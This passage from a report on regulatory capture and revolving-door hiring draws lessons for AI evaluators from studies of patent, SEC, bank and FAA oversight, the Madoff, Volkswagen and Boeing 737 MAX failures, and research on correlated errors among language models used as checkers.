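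The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common, if crude, measure of an invention's importance. Examiners also asked future employers to narrow their claims less. Examination normally adds about 65 words to a patent's broadest claim, mostly limits on what it covers, but future employers had to add 12 to 14 fewer.

Supervisors are supposed to review every decision, but they have their own caseloads and a reason to keep output high. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

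But the examiners who went on to law firms did good work when no possible employer was involved. Later patents cited those grants 6% to 9% more often than their colleagues' grants. The patent office might therefore lose some of its better examiners if such moves were banned, and Tabakovic and Wollmann don't recommend a ban.

Employers of credit rating analysts can also reward both competence and favours. Emery and Faccio describe a study by Kempf of 245 analysts at the ratings agency Moody's. Investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate, but each bank was also more likely to hire analysts who had been lenient to it.

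Drug reviewers are perhaps an even better match for AI evaluators, because they decide whether a company's product is safe enough to sell, but the evidence on them is limited. Of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, according to a count by Bien and Prasad that Emery and Faccio cite. The count shows that such moves are common, but not whether those 15 were more lenient than the other 40.

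An AI evaluator may be more tempted than a patent examiner to favor a future employer. That employer could be the model's developer, with a whole product launch at stake, while a law firm that hires an examiner gains some fees and a pleased client from each grant. But an AI testing body handles few models compared with the patent office's hundreds of thousands of applications, so each decision should get more attention from managers and the press.

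### What firms get from hiring a regulator

Investors seem to think that hiring a former regulator makes a financial firm more valuable. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced such a hire. For a bank worth $10 billion, that is $60 million. The rise doesn't show whether investors expected the firm to get better advice or better treatment from regulators. According to Emery and Faccio, Shive and Forster also found that firms took less risk after the appointment, partly because they managed risk more actively. This favours the explanation that firms gain from the former regulator's knowledge, since a firm that had bought protection would have less reason to be careful.

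Emery and Faccio studied government contracts using data on 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had at least one person who had worked for a US executive agency. After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. Companies that hired people who had been out of government for longer saw no such increase, which suggests that the value lies in current knowledge or contacts.

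The chance of a contract was also 75% higher in the year before the move. The job could have been a reward for the contract, but companies could also be winning contracts and then hiring someone who knows how to carry them out. The most powerful officials didn't drive the increase, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. But officials do sometimes trade favours for jobs. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, went to prison for approving an inflated deal with Boeing, where she hoped to work.

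The extra contracts seem to have cost the public money, whatever the reason for them. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract after hiring a former official, and the price increases were 24% larger. This happened mostly with simple contracts, where there are fewer legitimate reasons to renegotiate. AI companies also sell to governments, so an official who has both tested a company's models and advised on buying them would be useful to that company in both regulation and sales.

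### Arriving from industry

A regulator that wants technical skill quickly will probably recruit from the industry, and most of the studies above don't examine what those recruits do. Kubic and Toynbee examined 14 years of employment records for more than 250 SEC accountants who review company filings, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. About three quarters of these reviewers had ties to one of the four largest accounting firms.

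SEC teams that included a reviewer who had worked for the company's auditor found errors 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% for teams without one. Connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pushed less for corrections. Part of the gap might arise because clients of the largest auditors make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't explain why the effect is strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then tapers off. Toynbee suspects that the bias is unconscious, as Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict.

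deHaan and colleagues found no difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. The two results are compatible, because deHaan and colleagues asked whether these recruits were softer in general, and Kubic and Toynbee asked whether they were softer on their old employer's clients. For an AI regulator, this suggests that an engineer from one developer may be perfectly good at testing another developer's models, though with so few developers, she may also have friends at the second one.

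Recruits at the top of an agency could matter more than any reviewer. Cox and Thomas argued in 2019 that the revolving door for SEC division heads may expose regulators to cultural biases, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). A division head who thinks a certain kind of complaint is overblown can reduce the attention it gets by assigning staff to other work, without interfering in any individual case.

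Studies of individual cases can't detect this kind of influence. They include only the cases an agency chose to bring, and they usually compare people who worked under the same leaders. deHaan and colleagues, for example, adjusted for the year of each case, which removes the effects of recessions and new laws but also the effect of a boss who made every lawyer at the SEC softer at once. The research on agency heads comes closer and found more enforcement under people with industry careers. But an agency can bring many cases and still avoid the ones that matter most to the industry. At an AI regulator, the equivalent decision would be which dangers to test for.

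### Limits on what former regulators may do

Governments most often respond to the revolving door with cooling-off periods. In the United States, for a year after they leave, senior federal employees may not contact their former agency about its business or advise foreign bodies. The rule applies only to people paid above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Former employees covered by the rule can still take industry jobs, but they are less useful to employers during that year.

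Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, reasoned that staff who wanted to protect their industry prospects would try to earn slightly less than the threshold. They searched the pay records of 22 million federal employees for clusters just below it and found them at 33 agencies. An estimated 49% of staff at these agencies responded to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 a year. An earlier draft, *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), put these figures at 31% and $11,000, so the exact numbers clearly depend on the method. The basic pattern is much firmer, because the SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013 and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014.

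This evidence is valuable because it shows what people do while they still work for the government. Most other studies begin after someone has left and rely on guesses about what that person had wanted.

After the SEC's exemption ended, its attorneys above the threshold brought more enforcement actions. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that these attorneys had less to gain from industry and so less reason to be lenient. Some of the increase could reflect sorting, if the attorneys who most wanted industry jobs had moved below the threshold and left stricter colleagues above it. If the conclusion is right, it fills a gap that deHaan and colleagues couldn't. SEC lawyers may have fought hard in the cases they brought, but brought fewer than they would have if they hadn't been thinking about their next job.

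Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with clusters below the threshold imposed fewer rules and less paperwork. This evidence is weaker because those agencies differ from others in many ways, including how independent they are.

To compare remedies, the researchers built a model of how people choose between government and industry, and fitted it to their estimates.

| Change in policy (simulated) | Leniency | People willing to work for the government |
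|---|---|---|
| End the one-year limit | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend the limit to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient regulators | −50% | −4.1% |

Longer limits have very little effect in this model, partly because staff can avoid them by staying under the threshold. Better checking of regulators' decisions has a large effect, but it also makes the job less attractive to people who had hoped to profit from leniency. For every 1% of recruits lost, better checking reduces leniency by about 12%, compared with about 4% for the longer limit. These numbers come from a simulation and no agency has tried the policy, so the ranking of the two options is more reliable than the estimated sizes of their effects.

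Other evidence is more favorable to cooling-off periods. Emery and Faccio cite research by Tenekedjieva on US state insurance commissioners, 38% of whom moved into the insurance industry after their terms. Laws that restricted such moves led to stricter oversight. Emery and Faccio also find that companies gain no contracts from people who left government more than two years earlier, which suggests that a two-year limit would remove much of the benefit companies hope to get from hiring them. But such a limit might not deter an AI company from hiring an engineer, because the company would presumably want her to build and test models, which she could do without contacting her old agency.

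Cooling-off periods can also apply to people who join a regulator from industry. The SEC reviewers in Kubic and Toynbee's study had a 3% chance of reviewing a client of their former firm in their first year, but a 25% chance in their second. Since the bias lasted at least three years, Kubic thinks a longer wait would help. Toynbee points out that the SEC may not have enough reviewers for this. An AI testing body would have even more trouble, because barring all of a company's former engineers from testing its models might leave nobody who understands them.

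### The cost to recruitment

Limits on later jobs make a government job less attractive, especially to the people an agency most wants. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi analysed the careers of more than 35,000 bank regulators and found that the most educated stayed the shortest time, according to PBS. They argue that the prospect of an industry career may help agencies hire better staff. Similarly, the federal employees who kept their pay below the threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues.

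Agencies may exaggerate the problem, though. The SEC had defended its exemption from the one-year limit by saying the limit made it hard to recruit talented people from industry. In 2013, however, it said it no longer had undue hardship in finding qualified staff, the watchdog group POGO reports in *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*. The timing may have helped, because Duchin and Wang found that senior regulators were much more likely to move into government during recessions, and the job market for lawyers and accountants was probably still weak after the financial crisis. An AI regulator competing for engineers during a boom can't count on such favorable hiring conditions.

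### Supervisors who take turns

Rotation is another common proposal, on the theory that supervisors who move on regularly have less time to grow close to a firm. The best-known study of rotation in banking examines agencies that take turns rather than individual staff. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses a US rule under which state and federal supervisors alternate in examining the same state-chartered bank. Because the law fixes the schedule, neither supervisor can choose the easier banks. Examinations occur every 12 or 18 months, and the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

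Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. So the state supervisors seem to have been too lenient, rather than the federal ones too strict.

An earlier abstract by Agarwal and colleagues said that capture by industry and differences in staff could explain some of the gap, but the 2013 version found no support for the revolving door as a cause. It attributed the gap to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and their smaller staffs and budgets.

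Both causes are relevant to AI. The shortage of resources supports the case for technical capacity, because it suggests that some leniency comes only from a lack of means. But a better-staffed AI regulator could still go easy on companies that its government sees as national champions, much as the states went easy on local banks, even if none of its staff wanted to work for those companies.

Alternating supervisors revealed the leniency by producing two judgements of the same bank, but the study doesn't show that alternation reduces leniency, because it had no comparison group of banks with a single supervisor. Two AI testing bodies that took turns testing one developer's models could be compared in the same way, although the models would change more between tests than a bank does between examinations.

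### Which way the incentives point for AI evaluators

The results depend heavily on the setting. This is the main argument of *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026), which traces the backgrounds of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest US companies and proposes that limits on regulators' later jobs vary by agency and destination. Comparing SEC lawyers with patent examiners suggests which differences matter most.

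| | Who can see that someone was tough | Possible employers | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyers | Anyone who reads the court record | Many law firms | Colleagues on the case, opposing lawyers and a judge |
| Patent examiners | Mainly the applicant's law firm | Many law firms, including those whose applications they judge | A busy supervisor |
| Evaluators of frontier AI | Often only the developer, unless the results are public | A few developers, plus universities, non-profits and auditors | Few outsiders have the access to repeat a test |

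An SEC lawyer who wins a hard case does so in public, so uninvolved firms can be impressed by her work. If an AI evaluator's best finding goes into a confidential report, the only company that learns how good she is will be the developer with reason to resent the finding. Publishing results with the testers' names would give other employers a reason to reward good work. Developers could also use the names to avoid hiring those testers, so publication makes most sense if there are enough employers outside the industry.

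The small number of frontier developers is the least encouraging feature. Patent examiners were lenient to law firms they might join, even though they had many to choose from. But firms that hired at least one examiner filed only 29% of the applications, so most of an examiner's work involved no obvious future employer. In contrast, nearly every company whose frontier models an AI evaluator tests might want to hire her. None of the lawyers in deHaan and colleagues' sample joined a firm they had faced in a case, perhaps because it would have looked bad. An evaluator who had tested all the leading developers' models couldn't avoid joining a company she had evaluated if she wanted to work on frontier models in industry.

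Demand from employers other than AI developers could give evaluators more reason to be tough. The SEC lawyers whose careers benefited most from tough enforcement went to firms that sell expertise about the SEC. Independent AI auditors, insurers and specialist law firms might one day value former evaluators for similar reasons, though many of them would depend on the developers for business.

Checking the work is the condition a regulator can change most easily. In the SEC's filing reviews, teams with one connected member still found fewer errors, so putting several people on a team isn't enough. A better safeguard would be to have a second group with no ties to the company repeat some evaluations from scratch, without knowing the first result. This would take time and computing power, and the developer would have to allow access, but it would catch a careless evaluator as well as a biased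 one.

Eckstein and colleagues also want agencies to collect data on where their former staff go. AI testing bodies could start now, but firm conclusions will take years, partly because a small testing body may lose only a handful of people a year to industry. Even with data on 336 lawyers and 18 years of cases, some of deHaan and colleagues' results barely reached statistical significance.

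## Case histories of regulators with and without their own experts

Official inquiries into failures give better evidence of what regulators' staff knew when they decided to trust a firm than career records, which show only where those staff went next. Investigators can read internal emails and question people under oath. The inquiries into Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX are detailed enough to trace who had the technical knowledge, who acted on it and, less certainly, what would have happened otherwise.

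### Madoff and the check that nobody finished

Madoff ran a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money while claiming to earn it by trading shares and options. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people to find out how the agency had missed the fraud. According to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992. One was submitted in three versions between 2000 and 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including a volume of options trading that seemed impossible.

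The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations that touched on Madoff's investment business. The decisive check was simple, since staff only had to ask somebody other than Madoff whether the trades had taken place. They came close several times:

- In 1992, staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares centrally for US brokers, but they got the records from Madoff instead of from the company.
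- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, examiners drafted a request for independent trading data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In the other, a manager asked the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades, and it replied that there had been no activity in the account for that period. The manager didn't follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
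- Enforcement staff later asked whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. They learned that he held none, and went no further.

The two examinations in 2004 and 2005 overlapped, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one of them.

There is unusually good evidence of what would have happened if examiners had obtained the right data. In a review for the SEC (2009), outside consultants repeated parts of the examinations and showed that such data would have uncovered Madoff's fraud. Talking Points Memo reports that Madoff told the inspector general he had once thought investigators would call the Depository Trust Company on Monday morning and "this will be over".

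Lack of skill explains much of this. Kotz describes the teams as relatively inexperienced and says the enforcement staff did not see the significance of the analysis in the most detailed complaint. Examiners also accepted poor answers. Madoff once attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. The bluffing regulators Hakenes and Schnabel describe give way to arguments that are hard to follow, but Madoff's explanation was easy to follow.

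An empty trading account should puzzle even a non-expert, and some of the staff seem to have lacked confidence more than knowledge. The SEC review found that one team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that collected money for Madoff. The law firm Cooley notes that Madoff's reputation as a broker was cited as a possible reason why one inexperienced team did not ask more, which is the deference to status that Kwak describes. The SEC also had its own economists. Kotz was considering remedies that included joint training with them and teaching investigators when to ask other parts of the agency for help, so some of the missing expertise may have been available within the agency.

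Kotz found no evidence that money, family ties or senior officials influenced the SEC's work, even though an assistant director there had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her. To outsiders, the case could easily have looked like capture. But the inquiry was better suited to finding improper connections than unconscious deference, so cultural capture may still have played some part.

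The failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and this reassured some of them. Private firms with no power to demand documents looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. An AI testing body could do similar harm. If it tests a model badly and finds nothing, the developer can cite the test, and the public may be worse informed than if there had been no test.

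### Volkswagen and the car that recognised the test

Volkswagen deceived a regulator that measured emissions. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test. The cars limited their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, during the test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road.

Outsiders found the first evidence when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. The council had hoped to show that diesels built for strict American limits ran cleanly on the road, and the engineers weren't looking for fraud. A BMW mostly did run cleanly, but two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard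 test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

The university published its results in 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. A regulator without a laboratory might have had to end its investigation there, but California's engineers tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The engineers then changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the standard cycle, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after California and the US Environmental Protection Agency had made clear that they would not approve its next diesels without an explanation.

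This case strongly supports independent measurement, but California had owned its laboratory all along, and the cars had passed there for years because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would be. Owning the equipment mattered less than being free to change the test and having staff who could devise a better one. An AI regulator that runs the same published test on every model would give developers a similar chance to prepare for it.

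In the European Union, by contrast, a carmaker needed approval from only one national authority to sell in every member country, and it could choose which one. It also paid a testing company, called a technical service, to carry out the tests or watch them, often in the carmaker's own laboratory. Both the authority and the testing company stood to lose business if they were demanding.

Yet Europe had independent measurements. The European Commission's research centre had tested diesel cars on the road and reported in 2011 that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limits allowed. A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that national authorities had not responded by searching for illegal software. The EU has since required member states to check cars already on sale, and has given the Commission power to order tests and impose fines.

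California's engineers may not be the only reason for its success, because Germany and California differed in other ways. Volkswagen is one of Germany's largest employers and had no comparable importance in California. German officials may have been lenient for the same reason that US state supervisors were lenient with local banks. American limits on nitrogen oxides were also stricter, which made the excess emissions harder to explain away.

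### Boeing and the experts inside the agency

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had many more specialists than the SEC teams that examined Madoff, and it could refuse to let an aircraft fly. It still certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it.

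The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

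These employees knew things that the FAA needed to know. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At least four of the employees with delegated authority knew about the test, but none told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

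In 2013, Boeing staff also agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that emphasising a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a lot of money at stake because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

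The FAA's own staff knew only parts of what Boeing was doing with MCAS. Boeing made the system more powerful at low speeds in March 2016. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew, because the change affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell other offices. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked a different FAA office to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash, and neither did the office that oversaw Boeing.

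The House committee reports that an international panel of aviation authorities judged that FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general similarly concluded that weak guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. So the FAA failed over MCAS mainly because it lacked information, though the panel also doubted that the oversight office had enough experienced people.

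In other disputes, the specialists had the facts, but their managers overruled them. One concerned the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder. FAA specialists thought it was too exposed to fragments from an exploding engine. In 1989, such fragments had cut the control lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died. At least six specialists refused to sign the document that would have let Boeing keep the design, and an expert panel and a review board supported them. FAA management eventually let Boeing keep it, against the recommendations of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

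Another dispute was about the copper foil in the 787 Dreamliner's wings, which protected the fuel from lightning. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without some of the foil before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's oversight office rejected it on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision. One FAA official suspected that Boeing had built the wings first so that a refusal would look too expensive.

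Neither dispute involved MCAS, so the two crashes don't prove that the overruled specialists were right. Managers are entitled to weigh cost against risk, and specialists in engine fragments will naturally worry about that hazard. An earlier dispute over the 787's lithium batteries is better evidence. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel box and that managers had left the decision to Boeing, which did not use one. Two batteries failed in January 2013, with smoke and fire, and the FAA then required a steel box. Collins was not neutral, since he also sat on the review board in the rudder dispute, but these events are consistent with his account.

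Staff at the FAA felt outmatched despite their expertise. In a survey of the agency's safety branch, one employee said meetings with Boeing were like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety branch responded, and people with grievances were probably more likely to do so.

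Democratic staff wrote the House report, which calls all this regulatory capture. Staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee also criticized the FAA, concluding that Boeing had improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. A later federal audit still found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth).

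Even the overruled experts were useful, because they put their objections in writing and Congress could later read them. If the FAA had employed nobody who understood rudder cables, its managers would have made the same decision and left no sign that it was controversial.

### Knowledge that no agency could afford

Defenders of delegation can reply that it gives a regulator access to expertise it could never hire. Aviation authorities worldwide delegate work to manufacturers' employees because those employees know the product best. To replace the 1,500 Boeing employees with its own staff, the FAA would have had to make its oversight office more than thirty times larger, and many of the recruits would presumably have come from Boeing.

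The safety record also supports this reply. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and the DOT Office of Inspector General, which has criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing, accepts that the agency's safety record has historically been excellent. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Better training and air traffic control may explain much of the low number of deaths, but it is hard to argue from these figures that delegation is reckless in itself.

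How the delegation works seems to matter a lot. Before the FAA changed its system in the 2000s, each engineer who acted for it at a manufacturer had a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed these engineers, and they dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for a worried engineer to tell anyone outside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

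The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. That division is sensible, but the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's description to decide what counted as new. A regulator that delegates can manage with far fewer engineers than the company has, but it still needs enough of them, with enough access, to decide for itself what is new.

This may be the hardest part for AI regulators to copy, because they have less routine work to hand over. Most of a new airliner resembles the last one, but developers often can't predict what a new AI model will be able to do. The same question arises wherever a regulator relies on a firm's knowledge, as when banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models or AI companies pay private auditors.

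### Comparing the cases

| | Who had the crucial knowledge | What happened to it | Evidence that acting on it would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | Complainants, and institutions with trading records | SEC staff didn't follow it up | Strong: consultants repeated the checks |
| Volkswagen in the US | University engineers, then California's laboratory | California kept testing until Volkswagen confessed | Strong: it did help |
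| Boeing's MCAS | Boeing staff and a few FAA test pilots | It didn't reach the FAA staff who needed it | Moderate: the judgement of later reviewers |
| Boeing's rudder cable | The FAA's own specialists | Managers overruled them | Weak: the crashes had another cause |

Technical capacity would have made the most difference at the SEC, where one competent examiner with permission to call the clearing house could have ended the fraud. It would have made the least difference in the rudder dispute, because the FAA already had it. An agency in the FAA's position needs rules about who can overrule a specialist and what reasons they must give.

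The Madoff and Volkswagen cases both depended on evidence that the firm didn't control. An AI regulator has fewer such sources. No clearing house records what a model did during training. A regulator could use cloud companies' records to confirm how much computing power a developer used, but the largest cloud companies also build AI models or invest in the companies that do. Access to the model itself would therefore matter more than access to the car did in California, where anyone could rent a Volkswagen and drive it.

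All three cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often experts succeed. When an FAA engineer makes an aircraft safer, nobody holds an inquiry. The House committee says that formal objections like the one over the rudder cable are relatively infrequent, which could mean that managers usually listen or that specialists usually give up.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 detailed warnings a year and ten of them are true. Staff who dismiss every one will be right 99% of the time, but a later inquiry will hear only about the ten. This is a fair defence of staff who can't investigate everything, but it is weaker when warnings are quick to check. If one person could test a warning in a day, about five people could test all 1,000 in a year. Some of the warnings were clear at the time. Private investors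 acted on the signs that the SEC dismissed, and a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

A regulator could collect the missing successes itself. An AI testing body, for example, could log every formal objection by its specialists, what managers decided, and what happened to the model afterwards. Researchers could then compare the objections managers accepted with those they rejected, instead of working backwards from a disaster.

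## Tests of whether regulators and firms share the same errors

California's engineers caught Volkswagen with a test that the company's software didn't recognise. A regulator that builds its tools on the same AI models as the firms it supervises may lose this independence, even if no firm bribes or hires its staff and none of them identify with the industry. If a model misses a certain kind of fraud, a bank that screens its transactions with that model will miss it too, and so may a supervisor who checks the bank with the same model.

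### How much the two sides share

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey, 65% of regulators and 63% of financial firms had internal workflows built on foundation models from outside suppliers. OpenAI supplied 48% of the regulators and 76% of the firms, so a randomly chosen regulator and firm would both be OpenAI customers about 36% of the time (48% × 76%). Google supplied 57% of firms but only 22% of regulators. The overlap is far from complete, partly because 24% of regulators used no foundation model at all, compared with 5% of firms.

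These figures count any use of a supplier, so they may overstate the overlap that matters. A regulator that drafts letters with an OpenAI model but screens banks' accounts with its own statistical software shares little of importance with the banks. The figures may also miss some overlap, because a bank's fraud software may contain a foundation model that the bank forgot to mention or doesn't know about. Few regulators collect data on firms' AI suppliers, so most couldn't say which firms use the same model as they do.

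Regulators still see the risks differently from financial firms and AI vendors. In the same survey, 43% of regulators named dependence on critical third parties as a top risk, compared with 28% of financial firms and 23% of AI vendors. Regulators were also more worried about models whose reasoning nobody can explain. Shared tools evidently haven't produced identical opinions, but a supervisor can distrust a supplier in general and still miss a particular mistake in its model.

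### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a firm's check and a regulator's check each miss 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% (10% × 10%). If the errors are correlated, both miss

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share that each check misses and *r* is the correlation between their errors. An *r* of 0 means the errors are independent, and an *r* of 1 means that the two checks always fail on the same problems. With an *r* of 0.5, both miss 5.5% (1% + 0.5 × 9%).

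| Out of 1,000 problems | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch | 810 | 855 |
| Only one check catches | 180 | 90 |
| Neither check catches | 10 | 55 |

The firm's own check misses 100 of the 1,000 problems. A regulator whose errors are independent of the firm's catches 90 of those, one whose errors are correlated with the firm's catches 45, and one with no tool might catch none. Shared errors therefore make technical capacity less valuable but not useless, unless people trust the second check more than they should. They might well do so, because the correlated checks give different results on only 90 problems, compared with 180 for independent checks, and so seem to confirm each other.

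Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general version for two checkers that miss different shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The share of problems that both the regulator and the firm miss can't exceed the lower of their two error rates. If the regulator's tool misses 2% of problems, at most 2% can get past both tools, however similar the tools are.

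### Whether language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) estimated these correlations for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It used 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

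A common supplier explains only some of this. On Helm, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the two effects were closer, at roughly 7 and 5 points. One pair of models on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A regulator that avoided a firm's supplier could therefore still have bought an almost exact copy of the firm's tool.

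Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the *r* in the formula depends on how often the models go wrong on the same questions. If a check can only report "problem" or "no problem", two checks that are both wrong about a case always give the same answer, so a regulator needs to know *r* instead.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

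Kohli converts this correlation into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With nine models (*k* = 9) and a correlation of *r* = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The best single model roughly matched the majority vote on the main dataset and beat it on two others.

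People also make more mistakes on hard cases, so any two checkers can be expected to share some errors. To account for this, Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much the human readers disagreed about them. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved.

Newer, more accurate models seem to share an even larger proportion of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The errors of the top models from different companies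 were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, all from Google.

On another dataset, designed for training models to respond safely, the same three models were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. Some of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key, because models that answer correctly will all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. When Hossain and colleagues tested this on a set of weaker models, reversing up to 10% of the answers in the key barely changed the correlation. But they chose those answers at random, and the mistakes in a real key may be systematic.

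Most of these tasks have little to do with supervising a company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes a little closer, since regulators have to answer legal questions. It reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An agency that polled many models would usually have had the correct answer among the results, but no reliable way to tell which one it was.

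### Models that mark other models' work

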